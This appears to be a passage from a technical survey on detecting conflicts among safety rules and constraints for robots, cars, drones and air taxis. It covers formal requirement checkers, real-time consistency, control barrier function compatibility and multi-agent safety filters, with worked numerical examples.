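The set of permitted actions is not always convex. Suppose a car must steer around an obstacle on either side, so u₂ must be at most −1 or at least 1. A second property forbids values below −0.5, and a third forbids values above 0.5. Each pair of properties leaves some steering angle, but all three together leave none, even though there is only one control. The engineer can treat "left or right" as a yes-or-no choice, like the choice between stopping and passing in the parked-car example. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*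 (2017) gives the corresponding limit. With k whole-number variables and d continuous ones, it is enough to check groups of up to 2ᵏ(d + 1) properties, if the constraints are otherwise convex.

| What the controller can vary | Largest group to check | Number of such groups among 20 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 | 190 |
| Braking and steering | 3 | 1,140 |
| Three continuous controls, such as a drone's thrust in three directions | 4 | 4,845 |
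| Braking, steering and one yes-or-no choice | 6 | 38,760 |

These numbers assume that each permitted set already accounts for what the brakes and steering can do. A simpler argument applies when the system chooses from a short list of actions. In a conflict, each action violates at least one property, so picking one violated property for each action gives a group that conflicts by itself. This is why the robot with four possible moves needed a check of four properties together.

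*Helly's Theorem* (2015), a survey of newer results, warns that checking every group is an inefficient way to solve a convex problem. Group checks are more useful when the set of properties changes. For a car that brakes and steers, adding a 21st property to 20 compatible ones requires 190 new checks, one for each triple that contains the new property.

Dividing properties by topic has no such justification. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 safety-related requirements for a robot that helps people dress into 117 distinct formal ones. They then used FRET, a NASA tool, to check whether any implementation could satisfy them all. FRET found two conflicts, both involving a rule that the robot must immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. When a spoken command is incomplete or background noise is overpowering, two other rules forbid the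 robot to confirm the command before using more than one channel of communication. The researchers proposed a correction but did not report whether the corrected set passed.

The check ran separately within each of six categories, such as safety and communication. Only 1,727 of the 6,786 possible pairs of requirements fall within a single category. The check could not have found a conflict between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement, though many of the pairs that span categories probably concern unrelated matters and cannot conflict. Even within the safety category, the solver crashed on one group of requirements and ran out of time on two others.

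### What the check misses

The check can miss conflicts if the model is inaccurate. For example, if the 1.9-metre figure for the car's width leaves out mirrors that add 0.2 metres, the parked-car conflict begins at p = 0.4, not 0.6, and the check misses it in every state in between. Overestimating the braking or steering capability can have the same effect, as Tan and Dimarogonas's example with two input limits illustrates.

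The check can also report conflicts in states that never occur. The query covers every state that meets the written conditions, including one in which the car is travelling at 30 metres per second a metre behind a lorry. A car that keeps its distance would not normally get into that state, but another driver could cut in and leave it in almost the same position. Before excluding a state, an engineer therefore needs evidence that neither the car nor anyone around it can bring it about. Chakraborty and colleagues had related false alarms in which several groups of requirements failed at the first moment, apparently because nobody had specified the robot's starting state.

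A solver can find conflicts only between properties that someone has written down. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) say in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* that encoding an entire traffic code is arduous, so researchers often start with part of it, such as the motorway rules. Mehdipour and colleagues write that the rules of the road include informal expectations of reasonable driving as well as traffic law. If the duty to make progress is left out, the check will report that a car can safely and lawfully wait behind the parked one, however long the queue behind it becomes.

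## Checking written rules that have exceptions and deadlines

Robots that work among people often have to follow rules with deadlines and exceptions, such as a duty to open a patient's curtain within half an hour unless the patient is undressed. These rules can conflict over time even if each is easy to follow on its own, so a check has to cover sequences of events, not just single states.

### A language close to English

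SLEEC is a small language for such rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* uses it for a robot that helps patients dress. One of the robot's rules is:

*when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed*

The two capitalized names are events, which happen at an instant. "underDressed" is a measure, which the robot can read at any time. "When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" introduces the response, "within" sets the time limit, and "unless" adds an exception. An exception can cancel the response, as it does here, or replace it with another. "Not" turns a response into a ban, so "not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes" forbids the robot from opening the curtain during the next 30 minutes. "Otherwise" adds a fallback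 for a missed deadline, such as calling a nurse if the robot has not opened the curtain after 30 minutes.

Rules with several exceptions are easy to misread, and the 31 rules for the dressing robot contain 39 exceptions. Suppose the robot must open the curtain unless the patient is undressed, in which case it must call a nurse, unless it is night. Some readers will think the last exception only cancels the duty to call a nurse. In SLEEC it applies to everything before it, so at night the robot does not have to open the curtain even if the patient is dressed.

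Time limits can also hide conflicts. In a pair of rules adapted from the paper, the robot must open the curtain within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must not open it for 30 minutes after the patient asks for privacy. The rules can conflict even though the ban is shorter than the time limit, but only if the patient asks ten minutes or more after the call, while the robot still has to open the curtain. For example, if the robot calls at 2:00 and has not yet opened the curtain when the patient asks for privacy at 2:15, it must open the curtain by 2:40 but may not do so until after 2:45. If the patient had asked at 2:05, the ban would have ended at 2:35, before the deadline.

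### Vacuous and situational conflicts

The paper presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a program that checks for two kinds of conflict. Let L be the set of all sequences of events that obey every rule.

- A rule is vacuously conflicting if no sequence in L triggers it. Whenever the rule applies, the robot ends up breaking that rule or another one.
- A rule is situationally conflicting if some history breaks no rule, ends by triggering this one, and has no continuation in L. The rule causes trouble in at least one situation, but perhaps not in others.

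Histories like the one that ends at 2:15 make the privacy rule situationally conflicting. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving vacuous conflicts first, because every situation that triggers a vacuously conflicting rule is also a situational conflict.

To see how the program finds a vacuous conflict, take the first curtain rule and add one that forbids opening the curtain for 40 minutes after any request. The program first turns the exception into a condition, so that the first rule applies when there is a request and the patient is not undressed. It then translates both rules into logic:

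- For every request at a time t when the patient is dressed, there is an opening at some time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 30.
- For every request at a time t, there is no opening at any time u with t ≤ u ≤ t + 40.

A solver could satisfy both statements with a day on which nobody requests anything. To test the first rule, the program therefore adds a request that triggers it, at a time t₀ when the patient is dressed. It also adds that a measure has only one value at a time, since otherwise the patient could be dressed and undressed at once. The first rule then requires an opening between t₀ and t₀ + 30, but the second forbids one at any time up to t₀ + 40. The solver proves that no sequence of events meets all the conditions, so the first rule is vacuously conflicting. The second is not, because a request from an undressed patient triggers it without a conflict.

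Finally, the program traces the proof back to the words in the rules that the contradiction depends on, and highlights them. The highlighting is important because the people who repair the rules may be lawyers or doctors. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that people without technical training find the output of an older checker, SLEECVAL, hard to interpret.

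Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to show that every continuation fails. LEGOS-SLEEC avoids much of this work by comparing time windows. It looks for a moment when an event triggers a rule whose response is already blocked by an inescapable obligation. At 2:15 in the curtain example, the new ban runs until 2:45 and the duty to open the curtain expires at 2:40, so each blocks the other.

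This method reports only real conflicts, but it can miss a dead end that a chain of rules creates. The paper gives an abstract example with four rules, which could apply to a cleaning robot. The robot must open a window within 5 minutes of a gas alarm, but must not open it for 4 minutes after spraying disinfectant. It must spray within 3 minutes of finding a spill, but not in the first minute after an alarm. Suppose the robot sprayed a minute ago, and the alarm now goes off just as it finds another spill. It cannot open the window for the next 3 minutes. By then it must have sprayed again, which extends the ban past the 5-minute deadline. The method does not report the situation at the time of the alarm, because no response is blocked yet. It should report a later situation, when the robot sprays.

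### Results for nine sets of rules

The researchers tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine case studies with 233 rules. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams and reviewed them by hand before the program checked them. The program checked for conflicts, redundant rules (those that follow from the others), rule sets so restrictive that the system could not do its job, and harms that the rules failed to prevent.

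| Case study | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Too restrictive | Harms not prevented | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for elderly and disabled people | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Protecting forests from pests and diseases | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-driving car that gives priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Body sensors that detect medical emergencies | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
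| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Factory robot that works with people | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Triage in a hospital emergency department | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Checking data-processing contracts | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring the driver's attention in a partly automated car | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives a total of 62 issues, but the counts for the case studies add up to 68, excluding false alarms. All six false alarms concerned harms that the teams had described too broadly, and none concerned a conflict.

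The program found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already removed them during their review. It did find 20 situational conflicts that remained after the review. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so it arose only in narrow circumstances. Twelve of these conflicts were in the two case studies about cars, which had only a fifth of the rules.

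The program took less than a minute per case study on a laptop, but repairing the rules took people more effort. Of the changes they made, 60% added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The team for the self-driving car added 20 rules to its original 19, so the expanded set needs to be checked again. One issue in the driver-monitoring case was too complex to resolve in the session.

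The rule writers co-authored the paper but did not help develop the program. They said the program would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review, but the study did not compare teams working with and without it.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 issues in what appear to be the same 233 rules, so the totals are uncertain. It also presents a new version of the program that lists only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. The old version listed the value of every measure at every moment of a conflict, which users found overwhelming. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one conflict with the old version and a different one with the new. They took about 40% less time on average with the new version, but part of the gain came from autocomplete, and four people are too few to be sure.

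### When a patient changes consent outdoors

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) returned to the body sensors, for which the earlier study had found no conflicts. This time they described the system's goals and tasks, including what it should do when a patient changes the consent settings, and a program translated the descriptions into SLEEC rules.

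LEGOS-SLEEC then found a situational conflict. One rule requires tracking to be under way within 300 seconds after the system starts to track a patient's vital signs outdoors. Another forbids outdoor tracking when the patient has switched to partial consent. If the switch takes effect during the outdoor task, the system breaks a rule whether it continues or stops.

Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group decided to anonymize the data, change how the system transmits it, and remove the rule against outdoor tracking. This made the rules consistent again, but a patient who withdraws consent to outdoor tracking will still be tracked, though anonymously. No patient took part in the decision.

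The written rules may also be weaker than the group intended. In SLEEC as the 2024 paper defines it, a ban without a time limit applies only at the instant of its trigger. If the same holds here, the two rules conflict only when the new settings take effect at the very end of the 300 seconds, and the system could resume tracking a moment later without breaking the ban.

### Whether any controller can keep the rules

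A situational conflict shows that the robot cannot follow all the rules after one particular history, but it may be able to avoid that history. In the curtain example, a robot that opens the curtain as soon as it has called for support avoids the conflict at 2:15. If the patient asked for privacy just before the call, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still have about ten minutes left. This plan fails only if the patient keeps repeating the request before the ban ends, so that the robot can never open the curtain.

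A set of rules is realizable if some controller can follow all of them whatever its surroundings do. The controller chooses its actions step by step, knowing what has happened so far but not what will happen next. Satisfiability is weaker because it requires only one sequence of events in which every rule holds, even if that sequence depends on events the controller cannot bring about.

*Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (Jéron, Markey and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two rules that are satisfiable but unrealizable. A system must respond to every request three or four time steps later. When it receives a repair signal, it must shut down five steps later for three steps, during which it cannot respond. Both rules can be met if, for example, no repair signal ever comes. But if a repair signal comes at step 0 and a request at step 3, the response is due at step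 6 or 7, and the system is off from step 5 through step 7. A request at step 2 causes the same problem, while requests at steps 1 and 4 do not, because the system can respond to them at steps 4 and 8. The rules are unrealizable because the controller decides only when to respond and cannot prevent a repair signal and a request from arriving at conflicting times.

Jéron and colleagues study a condition between these two, called real-time consistency, which requires that every history that has broken no rule so far can continue without breaking one. The two rules also fail this condition, but they meet it once a third rule forbids requests for five steps after a repair signal. A history with a request at step 3 then breaks the third rule immediately, so it no longer counts as a dead end.

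| Check | Question | The two rules | With the ban on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Does any sequence of events keep every rule? | Yes | Yes |
| Real-time consistency | Can every history that has broken no rule continue without breaking one? | No | Yes |
| Realizability | Can some controller keep every rule whatever its surroundings do? | No | Only if the ban is an assumption about the surroundings |

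The last entry depends on who sends the requests. If they come from people, the controller cannot enforce the ban, so adding it to the controller's rules changes nothing. The designers have to record it as an assumption, as in the contracts described earlier, and make sure it is true. Conversely, a set of rules can fail the test of real-time consistency and still be realizable, as the curtain rules do if the patient asks for privacy at most once.

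FRET, the NASA tool that Chakraborty and colleagues used for the dressing robot, checks realizability. Engineers enter requirements in a restricted form of English because, as *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains, ordinary English is ambiguous and mathematical notation is unintuitive. A typical requirement is that when the robot loses track of the user, it shall immediately stop moving. FRET translates each requirement into temporal logic and has a simulator that helps engineers check whether the translation matches what they meant. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) found FRET well suited to working out and understanding requirements in four case studies.

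FRET's realizability check ignores probabilities, so it treats a duty to do something with a probability of at least 0.9 as a duty to do it every time. The check can therefore report a conflict between rules that are compatible if the robot is allowed to fail occasionally.

### Timing errors in reviewed car requirements

Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011) introduced the test for real-time consistency in *rt-Inconsistency* and tried it on six sets of requirements for automotive projects at Bosch. Each set had already passed a thorough review, and a formal check confirmed that each was satisfiable. The new test still found errors in three sets. The engineers responsible acknowledged and fixed the errors, and one fix required a major revision of the requirements.

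The paper illustrates the problem using a signal that requests a test of infrared lamps. Under one requirement, the lamps must not stay off for more than 10 seconds after the signal. Under another, they must not be on in the 6 seconds after it. A short signal causes no conflict, because the lamps can come on between 6 and 10 seconds later. But if the signal starts at second 4 and lasts until second 10, the lamps must be on by second 14 under the first requirement and stay off until second 16 under the second.

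To resolve the conflict, the engineers could delete or weaken the second requirement. They could also add two requirements, that the signal lasts at most 3 seconds and that it then stays off for at least 10 seconds. The test does not show whether the conflict is due to a faulty requirement or a missing one.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such errors. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, by Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, describes a program in which one part switches an output on to meet one requirement and another part switches it off to meet a different one. When the requirements clash, the output depends on which part runs last. The error appears only if two inputs change at particular times, so most test runs would not show it.

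Control theorists have known about a similar problem since the 1980s, when Murray Wonham and Peter Ramadge developed supervisory control theory. A supervisor is a component that watches a system and forbids some of its next steps. It is nonblocking if it always leaves the system a way to finish its task. Wonham and Ramadge showed that two nonblocking supervisors can block the system when they run together.

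Suppose a hospital robot can reach a ward by a lift or an outdoor ramp, and finishes its task by docking at charger A or charger B. After a trip up the ramp, one supervisor forbids charger A because wet wheels would make the floor there slippery, and the other forbids charger B because it is in a sterile area. The robot can always dock somewhere under either supervisor alone, but under both it cannot dock if it has taken the ramp.

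The supervisors are compatible if every history that each of them could bring to completion alone also has a completion that both permit. If L₁ and L₂ are the sets of completed runs that the two supervisors allow, and a bar denotes the set of all beginnings of those runs, the condition is

L̅₁ ∩ L̅₂ = the set of all beginnings of runs in L₁ ∩ L₂

In the example, "take the ramp" is in the set on the left but not in the one on the right.

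### Translation, computing time and the choice of events

All these checks need rules in a formal language, and translating the rules takes time. Chakraborty and colleagues spent ten weeks on the dressing robot's requirements, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes monthly hour-long meetings over ten months for an aircraft engine controller.

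Much of the discussion concerns words with no exact meaning, such as "timely", which Chakraborty and colleagues turned into 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another. The number chosen can determine whether a conflict exists. If the shutdown in the repair example lasted one step instead of three, a single repair signal could never cause a conflict, because one of the two steps allowed for a response would always be free.

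Large sets of rules also take a lot of time and memory to check. In the worst case, the running time of Post and colleagues' method grows exponentially with the number of requirements. Langenfeld and colleagues report that one run took more than 90 minutes and that others ran out of memory. Their own program can check small groups of timed requirements, each with its own time limit, and they expect this to find most inconsistencies.

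But checking small groups of rules about sequences can produce false alarms, because adding a rule can remove a conflict, as the ban on requests did. This cannot happen with conflicts in a single state, where adding a property only removes permitted actions, so a conflict within a group remains a conflict in the full set. When Jéron and colleagues' method finds a dead end in a small group, it checks for a false alarm by testing the same history against all the other rules. If the history breaks none of them, the conflict is real. If it breaks one, the method adds that rule to the group and searches again.

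The results also depend on which events the rule writers name. If one team writes "OpenCurtain" and another writes "RaiseBlind" for the same movement, a program will not find a conflict between their rules unless someone tells it that the two are the same. Events can also be too coarse. The dressing robot must listen for the user's speech during its own audio messages, and it must stop the message when the user speaks. Chakraborty and colleagues found that these two requirements had become the same formula, which omits listening.

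Chakraborty and colleagues point out that "immediately" in FRET means in the same step of the model, so a rule set can pass every check even though the real robot's arm needs half a second to stop.

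## Checking whether properties can all be kept as the vehicle moves

Checking states one at a time can miss conflicts that develop over time, such as the one for the car 12 metres behind a stopped van. To find these conflicts, an engineer has to work out the states from which the vehicle can still keep all its properties.

The usual tool is the safe set of a property, which contains every state from which some course of action can satisfy the property forever. Suppose a car must never hit a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it at up to 8 metres per second squared. At v metres per second it needs v²/16 metres to stop, so the safe set contains the states in which the obstacle is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), that is 25 metres.

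### Why the overlap of two safe sets can be unsafe

If one team has computed the safe set S₁ of one property and another team the safe set S₂ of another, requiring the vehicle to stay in the overlap, S₁ ∩ S₂, is not enough. The car behind the van was in such an overlap, and it could keep either property but not both. The states from which a vehicle can keep both properties form a set S₁₂, which lies inside the overlap and may be much smaller. Checking whether a state is in S₁₂ is the equivalent, for motion, of checking whether a set of rules is realizable.

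Safe sets are easier to merge than to intersect. In *SafeSpace*, Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) start from several small regions in which a spacecraft with weak thrusters can satisfy a single safety constraint. Their union is also safe, because a spacecraft in any of the regions can follow that region's course of action. Merging does not help with conflicts, where the vehicle has to satisfy several constraints at once.

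### Braking between an obstacle and a follower

The difference between S₁ ∩ S₂ and S₁₂ can be large. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second in a single lane, with no room to swerve and a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead. Another car follows 10 metres behind at the same speed. Its driver starts braking one second after the first car does, at 6 metres per second squared. The first car has two properties to keep: it must not hit the obstacle, and it must not brake so hard that the follower hits it.

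If the car brakes steadily at a metres per second squared, it travels v²/(2a) metres before it stops.

- To avoid the obstacle, it has to stop within 30 metres. So 400/(2a) ≤ 30, which means a ≥ 6.7.
- The follower covers 20 metres before its driver reacts and 400/12 = 33.3 metres while braking, or 53.3 metres in total. It starts 10 metres behind, so the first car has to travel at least 43.3 metres before stopping. So 400/(2a) ≥ 43.3, which means a ≤ 4.6.

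No value of a meets both conditions, even though the state is in both safe sets. The obstacle is more than 25 metres away, so the car could stop in time if it ignored the follower, and it could avoid a collision with the follower by driving on if it ignored the obstacle.

More generally, let D be the gap to the obstacle, g the gap to the follower, and s the follower's stopping distance, including the distance it covers before its driver reacts. The first car has to stop after at most D metres and at least s − g metres, which is possible only if

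D + g ≥ s

Once both cars have stopped, the first car has to fit between the follower and the obstacle. The follower needs 53.3 metres to stop, but the two gaps add up to only 40 metres, so one of the collisions will happen however the first car varies its braking. Waiting to brake makes things worse, because the follower's driver reacts only once the first car starts to brake.

Slowing down earlier removes the conflict. At 15 metres per second, the follower's stopping distance is 15 + 225/12 = 33.8 metres, which is less than 40, and any steady braking between 3.8 and 4.7 metres per second squared satisfies both properties. Alternatively, the car could have started braking from 20 metres per second two-thirds of a second earlier, when the obstacle was 43.3 metres away.

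| Speed (metres per second) | Distance needed to avoid the obstacle (metres) | Distance needed to spare the follower as well (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 43.3 |
| 30 | 56.3 | 95.0 |

Between the two distances in each row, the car is in both safe sets but can no longer keep both properties. The last row assumes that the car can vary its braking.

The result depends heavily on the driver of the following vehicle. If that driver took two seconds to react, the car at 20 metres per second would have to start braking 63.3 metres from the obstacle. If that driver could also see the obstacle, less distance might be enough. A team that verified only the forward direction would have no reason to include any of these numbers in its model.

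### Control barrier functions

Engineers can derive S₁₂ for one lane with a few lines of algebra. For most vehicles they have to compute it numerically, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Many therefore use control barrier functions, which let them check a condition on the current action instead of analyzing the vehicle's whole future.

A barrier function h gives each state x a number that is zero or more inside the set where the vehicle should stay and negative outside it. In the definition used by Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, h is a control barrier function if there is a positive number α such that in every state some control input u satisfies

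ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The number α is called the gain. If α is 0.5 and h is 10, then h may fall by at most 5 per second. When h has dropped to 1, it may fall by at most 0.5 per second, and at zero it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts inside the set and always obeys the inequality therefore stays inside.

This makes it easy to build a safety filter, a component that keeps the vehicle in a safe set. The main controller proposes an input, and the filter picks the nearest input that satisfies the inequality.

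The definition covers only one function at a time. With several properties, the filter needs an input that satisfies every inequality at once, and nothing in the definition guarantees that there is one. For many vehicle models the rate of change depends linearly on the input, so each function gives an inequality of the form cᵢ(x) + dᵢ(x)·u ≥ 0. Cohen and colleagues call the inequalities compatible in a state if some input satisfies all of them, and use the following test. The inequalities are compatible exactly when, for all weights λᵢ of zero or more,

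Σ λᵢdᵢ(x) = 0 implies Σ λᵢcᵢ(x) ≥ 0

This is Farkas' lemma again: no weighted sum of the inequalities may be a contradiction.

The two braking limits have the same form, with u as the deceleration. The obstacle limit is u − 6.7 ≥ 0 and the follower limit is 4.6 − u ≥ 0. Adding them with equal weights cancels u and leaves −2.1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no deceleration satisfies both limits. If the obstacle were 43.3 metres away, its limit would be u − 4.6 ≥ 0. The sum would then be 0 ≥ 0, which is true, and braking at exactly 4.6 would satisfy both.

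If the inequalities are compatible in every state of the overlap, and the filter's output does not change too abruptly from one state to the next, the filter can always find an input that keeps the vehicle in all the sets, so the overlap is safe. The remaining task is to prove compatibility for every state, not just one.

Cohen and colleagues prove compatibility for box constraints, which keep each of several quantities between a lower and an upper limit. There must be as many quantities as control inputs, and the inputs must be able to steer each quantity independently. The proof applies the test above. The two limits on each quantity push the input in exactly opposite directions, and the pushes for different quantities are independent, so the input cancels out only if both limits on each quantity have the same weight. The remaining terms are positive multiples of the differences between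 upper and lower limits, so their sum cannot be negative.

The example is a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with total thrust and turning moment as its two inputs. The filter keeps the drone's height and tilt within limits even when the main controller aims for points outside them. But the tilt limit takes up one of the two places available for limits, so adding a limit on horizontal position is difficult.

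The guarantee also leaves out the motors' limits. With the gains in the drone example, the inequality for the minimum height is ḧ + 2ḣ + h ≥ 0, where h is now the height above the minimum and ḧ is the upward acceleration. Suppose the drone is level, 15 metres above the minimum, and descending at 15 metres per second. The filter requires an upward acceleration of at least 15 metres per second squared, which takes a thrust of about two and a half times the drone's weight. If the motors can produce only twice the weight, no available input satisfies the inequality. Yet this drone would stop in about 11.5 metres at full thrust, while still above the minimum height. The conflict is due to the choice of gains, so better gains could remove it.

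### Certifying a whole region

Constraints that are compatible at every tested state can still conflict at states in between. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2025) gives an example with one state variable x between 0 and 3. One constraint requires an input of at least x, and another allows at most (10 − x)/(x − 4)². At x = 0 any input from 0 to 0.625 is allowed, and at x = 3 any input from 3 to 7. But at x = 1.5 no input works, because it would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.36.

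The paper gives three tests for when compatibility at the corners of a region guarantees compatibility everywhere inside it. All three account for input limits and require the constraints to curve in suitable directions.

- The quickest test works out a range of suitable values for each input separately. It applies if each input has a consistent effect on all the constraints at each corner.
- Another looks for a single input that satisfies every constraint at every corner. A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, can find one if it exists.
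- If no single input works, the third test checks whether a weighted average of the inputs chosen for the corners works at the corresponding average of the corner states. This always succeeds if the effect of the inputs on the constraints is the same in every state.

In one example, three connected rooms each have a heater, and all three temperatures must stay between 25 and 30 degrees. The range test does not apply, because opening a valve helps satisfy the lower limit but works against the upper one. Solving the linear program shows that setting every heater valve to 0.78 satisfies all six constraints throughout the region. If all three tests fail, the constraints may still be compatible. Dividing the region into smaller pieces might show whether they are, but the paper leaves a systematic way of choosing the pieces to future work.

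*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a conclusive test for linear models with linear safety limits. It works when the constraints fall into groups that each depend on the inputs through a single number, as all the constraints on a braking car do. Each constraint sets a lower or an upper limit on its group's number, so the test checks that no lower limit exceeds an upper limit in the same group, as in the earlier check of braking forces. The limits of the brakes or motors can be included in this comparison as long as the numbers for different groups can vary independently. Solving a linear program then shows whether the constraints are compatible throughout a region.

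The method can also distinguish conflicts that tuning can remove from those that need a redesign. Raising a gain loosens a constraint in proportion to the remaining safety margin. If two constraints conflict in a state where neither has any margin left, no choice of gains will remove the conflict. The designers then have to change something else, such as the limits or the region where the vehicle operates.

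In one example, a vehicle on a line can accelerate by at most 2 units in either direction. The original filter requires an acceleration of 2.6 at position 2 and velocity −2.8, which exceeds that limit. The researchers lowered one gain for each of the two position limits, which forces the vehicle to approach those limits more slowly and so excludes this state. They calculated that the remaining gains had to be at least 7/19, or about 0.37, and chose 0.4. The filter now always has an input available, but the vehicle may no longer start from some states that the old design accepted.

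They also simulated an aircraft with limits on its roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The guarantee for box constraints does not apply here, because there are three limited quantities and only two inputs, the aileron and the rudder. A filter that handled only roll rate and sideslip let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The new filter kept all three quantities within their limits, with a peak sideways load of 0.00771 g. The simulation used a nonlinear model of the aircraft, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the linear model used to design the filter.

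### Leaky corners

Specialists in computing safe sets call the states that are in the overlap but not in S₁₂ "leaky corners". They are a particular problem for groups of aircraft, because engineers usually compute safe sets for two aircraft at a time. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, demonstrate this with three air taxis. The air taxis have to fly at 60 knots or more, and at their normal speed of 110 knots (57 metres per second) their tightest turn has a radius of about 570 metres.

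In the example, air taxi 1 is flying east at 110 knots. About 1.3 kilometres ahead, air taxi 2 is approaching from one side of its path at the same speed, and air taxi 3 from the other side at 60 knots. Each pair is inside its safe set. The safety filters keep air taxis 1 and 2 apart when only those two are present, but with all three present, they come closer together than the required distance, even though all of them act to avoid it.

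Computing the true safe set for all three would remove the problem but is much harder. Five numbers describe a pair of air taxis: their relative position (two numbers), their relative heading and their two speeds. The researchers computed the safe set for a pair within an hour on one graphics processor. Three air taxis need nine numbers, so a grid with 50 values for each number has more than six million times as many states for three air taxis as for a pair.

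Choi and colleagues instead try to keep the aircraft away from leaky corners. They prove that one aircraft can stay clear of all the others if two conditions hold:

- Each of the others is far enough away that it and this aircraft could avoid each other by cooperating.
- At most one of the others is so close that it could force a loss of separation by behaving as badly as possible.

The aircraft can then cooperate with the close one, and each of the others can keep its distance whatever those two do.

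*A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar idea to add one vehicle to a group that already has a method for avoiding collisions. The extra vehicle is safe if it is in potential conflict with at most one member of the group until the group has resolved its own conflict. When the method cannot guarantee this, one vehicle has to leave, for example by changing altitude. According to Choi and colleagues, the collision-avoidance systems on today's airliners also assume that no conflict involves more than two aircraft, and they rely on earlier planning to ensure this. That assumption may fail in dense air taxi traffic.

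The method of Choi and colleagues has three layers. The first is a neural network, trained by trial and error, that steers each aircraft towards its destination. During training, it receives a penalty when more than one other aircraft is within a certain range and getting closer. For the air taxis, this range is 4,600 feet when the required separation is 2,200 feet. The second layer picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the most urgent threat. The third is a safety filter that adjusts the network's action to avoid that neighbour.

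Three small drones flew through two shared waypoints. Using the new method, all three finished in 12.95 seconds. Using a network trained without the safety filter, they took 25.29 seconds, because during the flight the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint and that drone had to come round again. In a simulation with eight drones, the new method had no near collisions (moments when two drones were closer than the required distance), while two earlier methods had them in about 9% of the recorded data.

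They also simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area with a required separation of 1,500 feet. In one scenario, eight routes merge into a single corridor, and in the other, two corridors cross.

| Training method | Merging: average travel time (seconds) | Merging: near collisions (% of data) | Crossing: average travel time (seconds) | Crossing: near collisions (% of data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
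| No safety filter and no penalty | 675.6 | 0.055 | 987.4 | 0.058 |
| Safety filter only | 617.9 | 0.042 | 780.5 | 0.129 |
| Safety filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021 | 660.8 | 0.056 |

Travel time improves greatly in both scenarios, but the safety results are less impressive. Where the corridors cross, the full method had only slightly fewer near collisions than training that ignored safety, and training with the filter alone more than doubled them. Near collisions still occurred in both scenarios, as one would expect if some aircraft still entered leaky corners.

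Choi and colleagues say that finding leaky corners without repeating the whole computation for all the constraints together remains an open problem. Their proof covers only one aircraft's separation from its neighbours. It does not rule out interference between the neighbours' manoeuvres, and checking for that would mean analysing an enormous number of combinations. The method is also limited to two dimensions for now, so the aircraft cannot climb or descend to avoid each other.

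### Dividing duties between vehicles

Another way to avoid these conflicts is to divide responsibility between vehicles so that no vehicle ever has conflicting duties. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, takes this approach. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) states its five common-sense rules mathematically. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they cannot see well, and avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

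In a single lane, the rear car has to keep a distance large enough for the worst case, in which the car in front brakes hard and the rear car accelerates until it reacts. If vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the required distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

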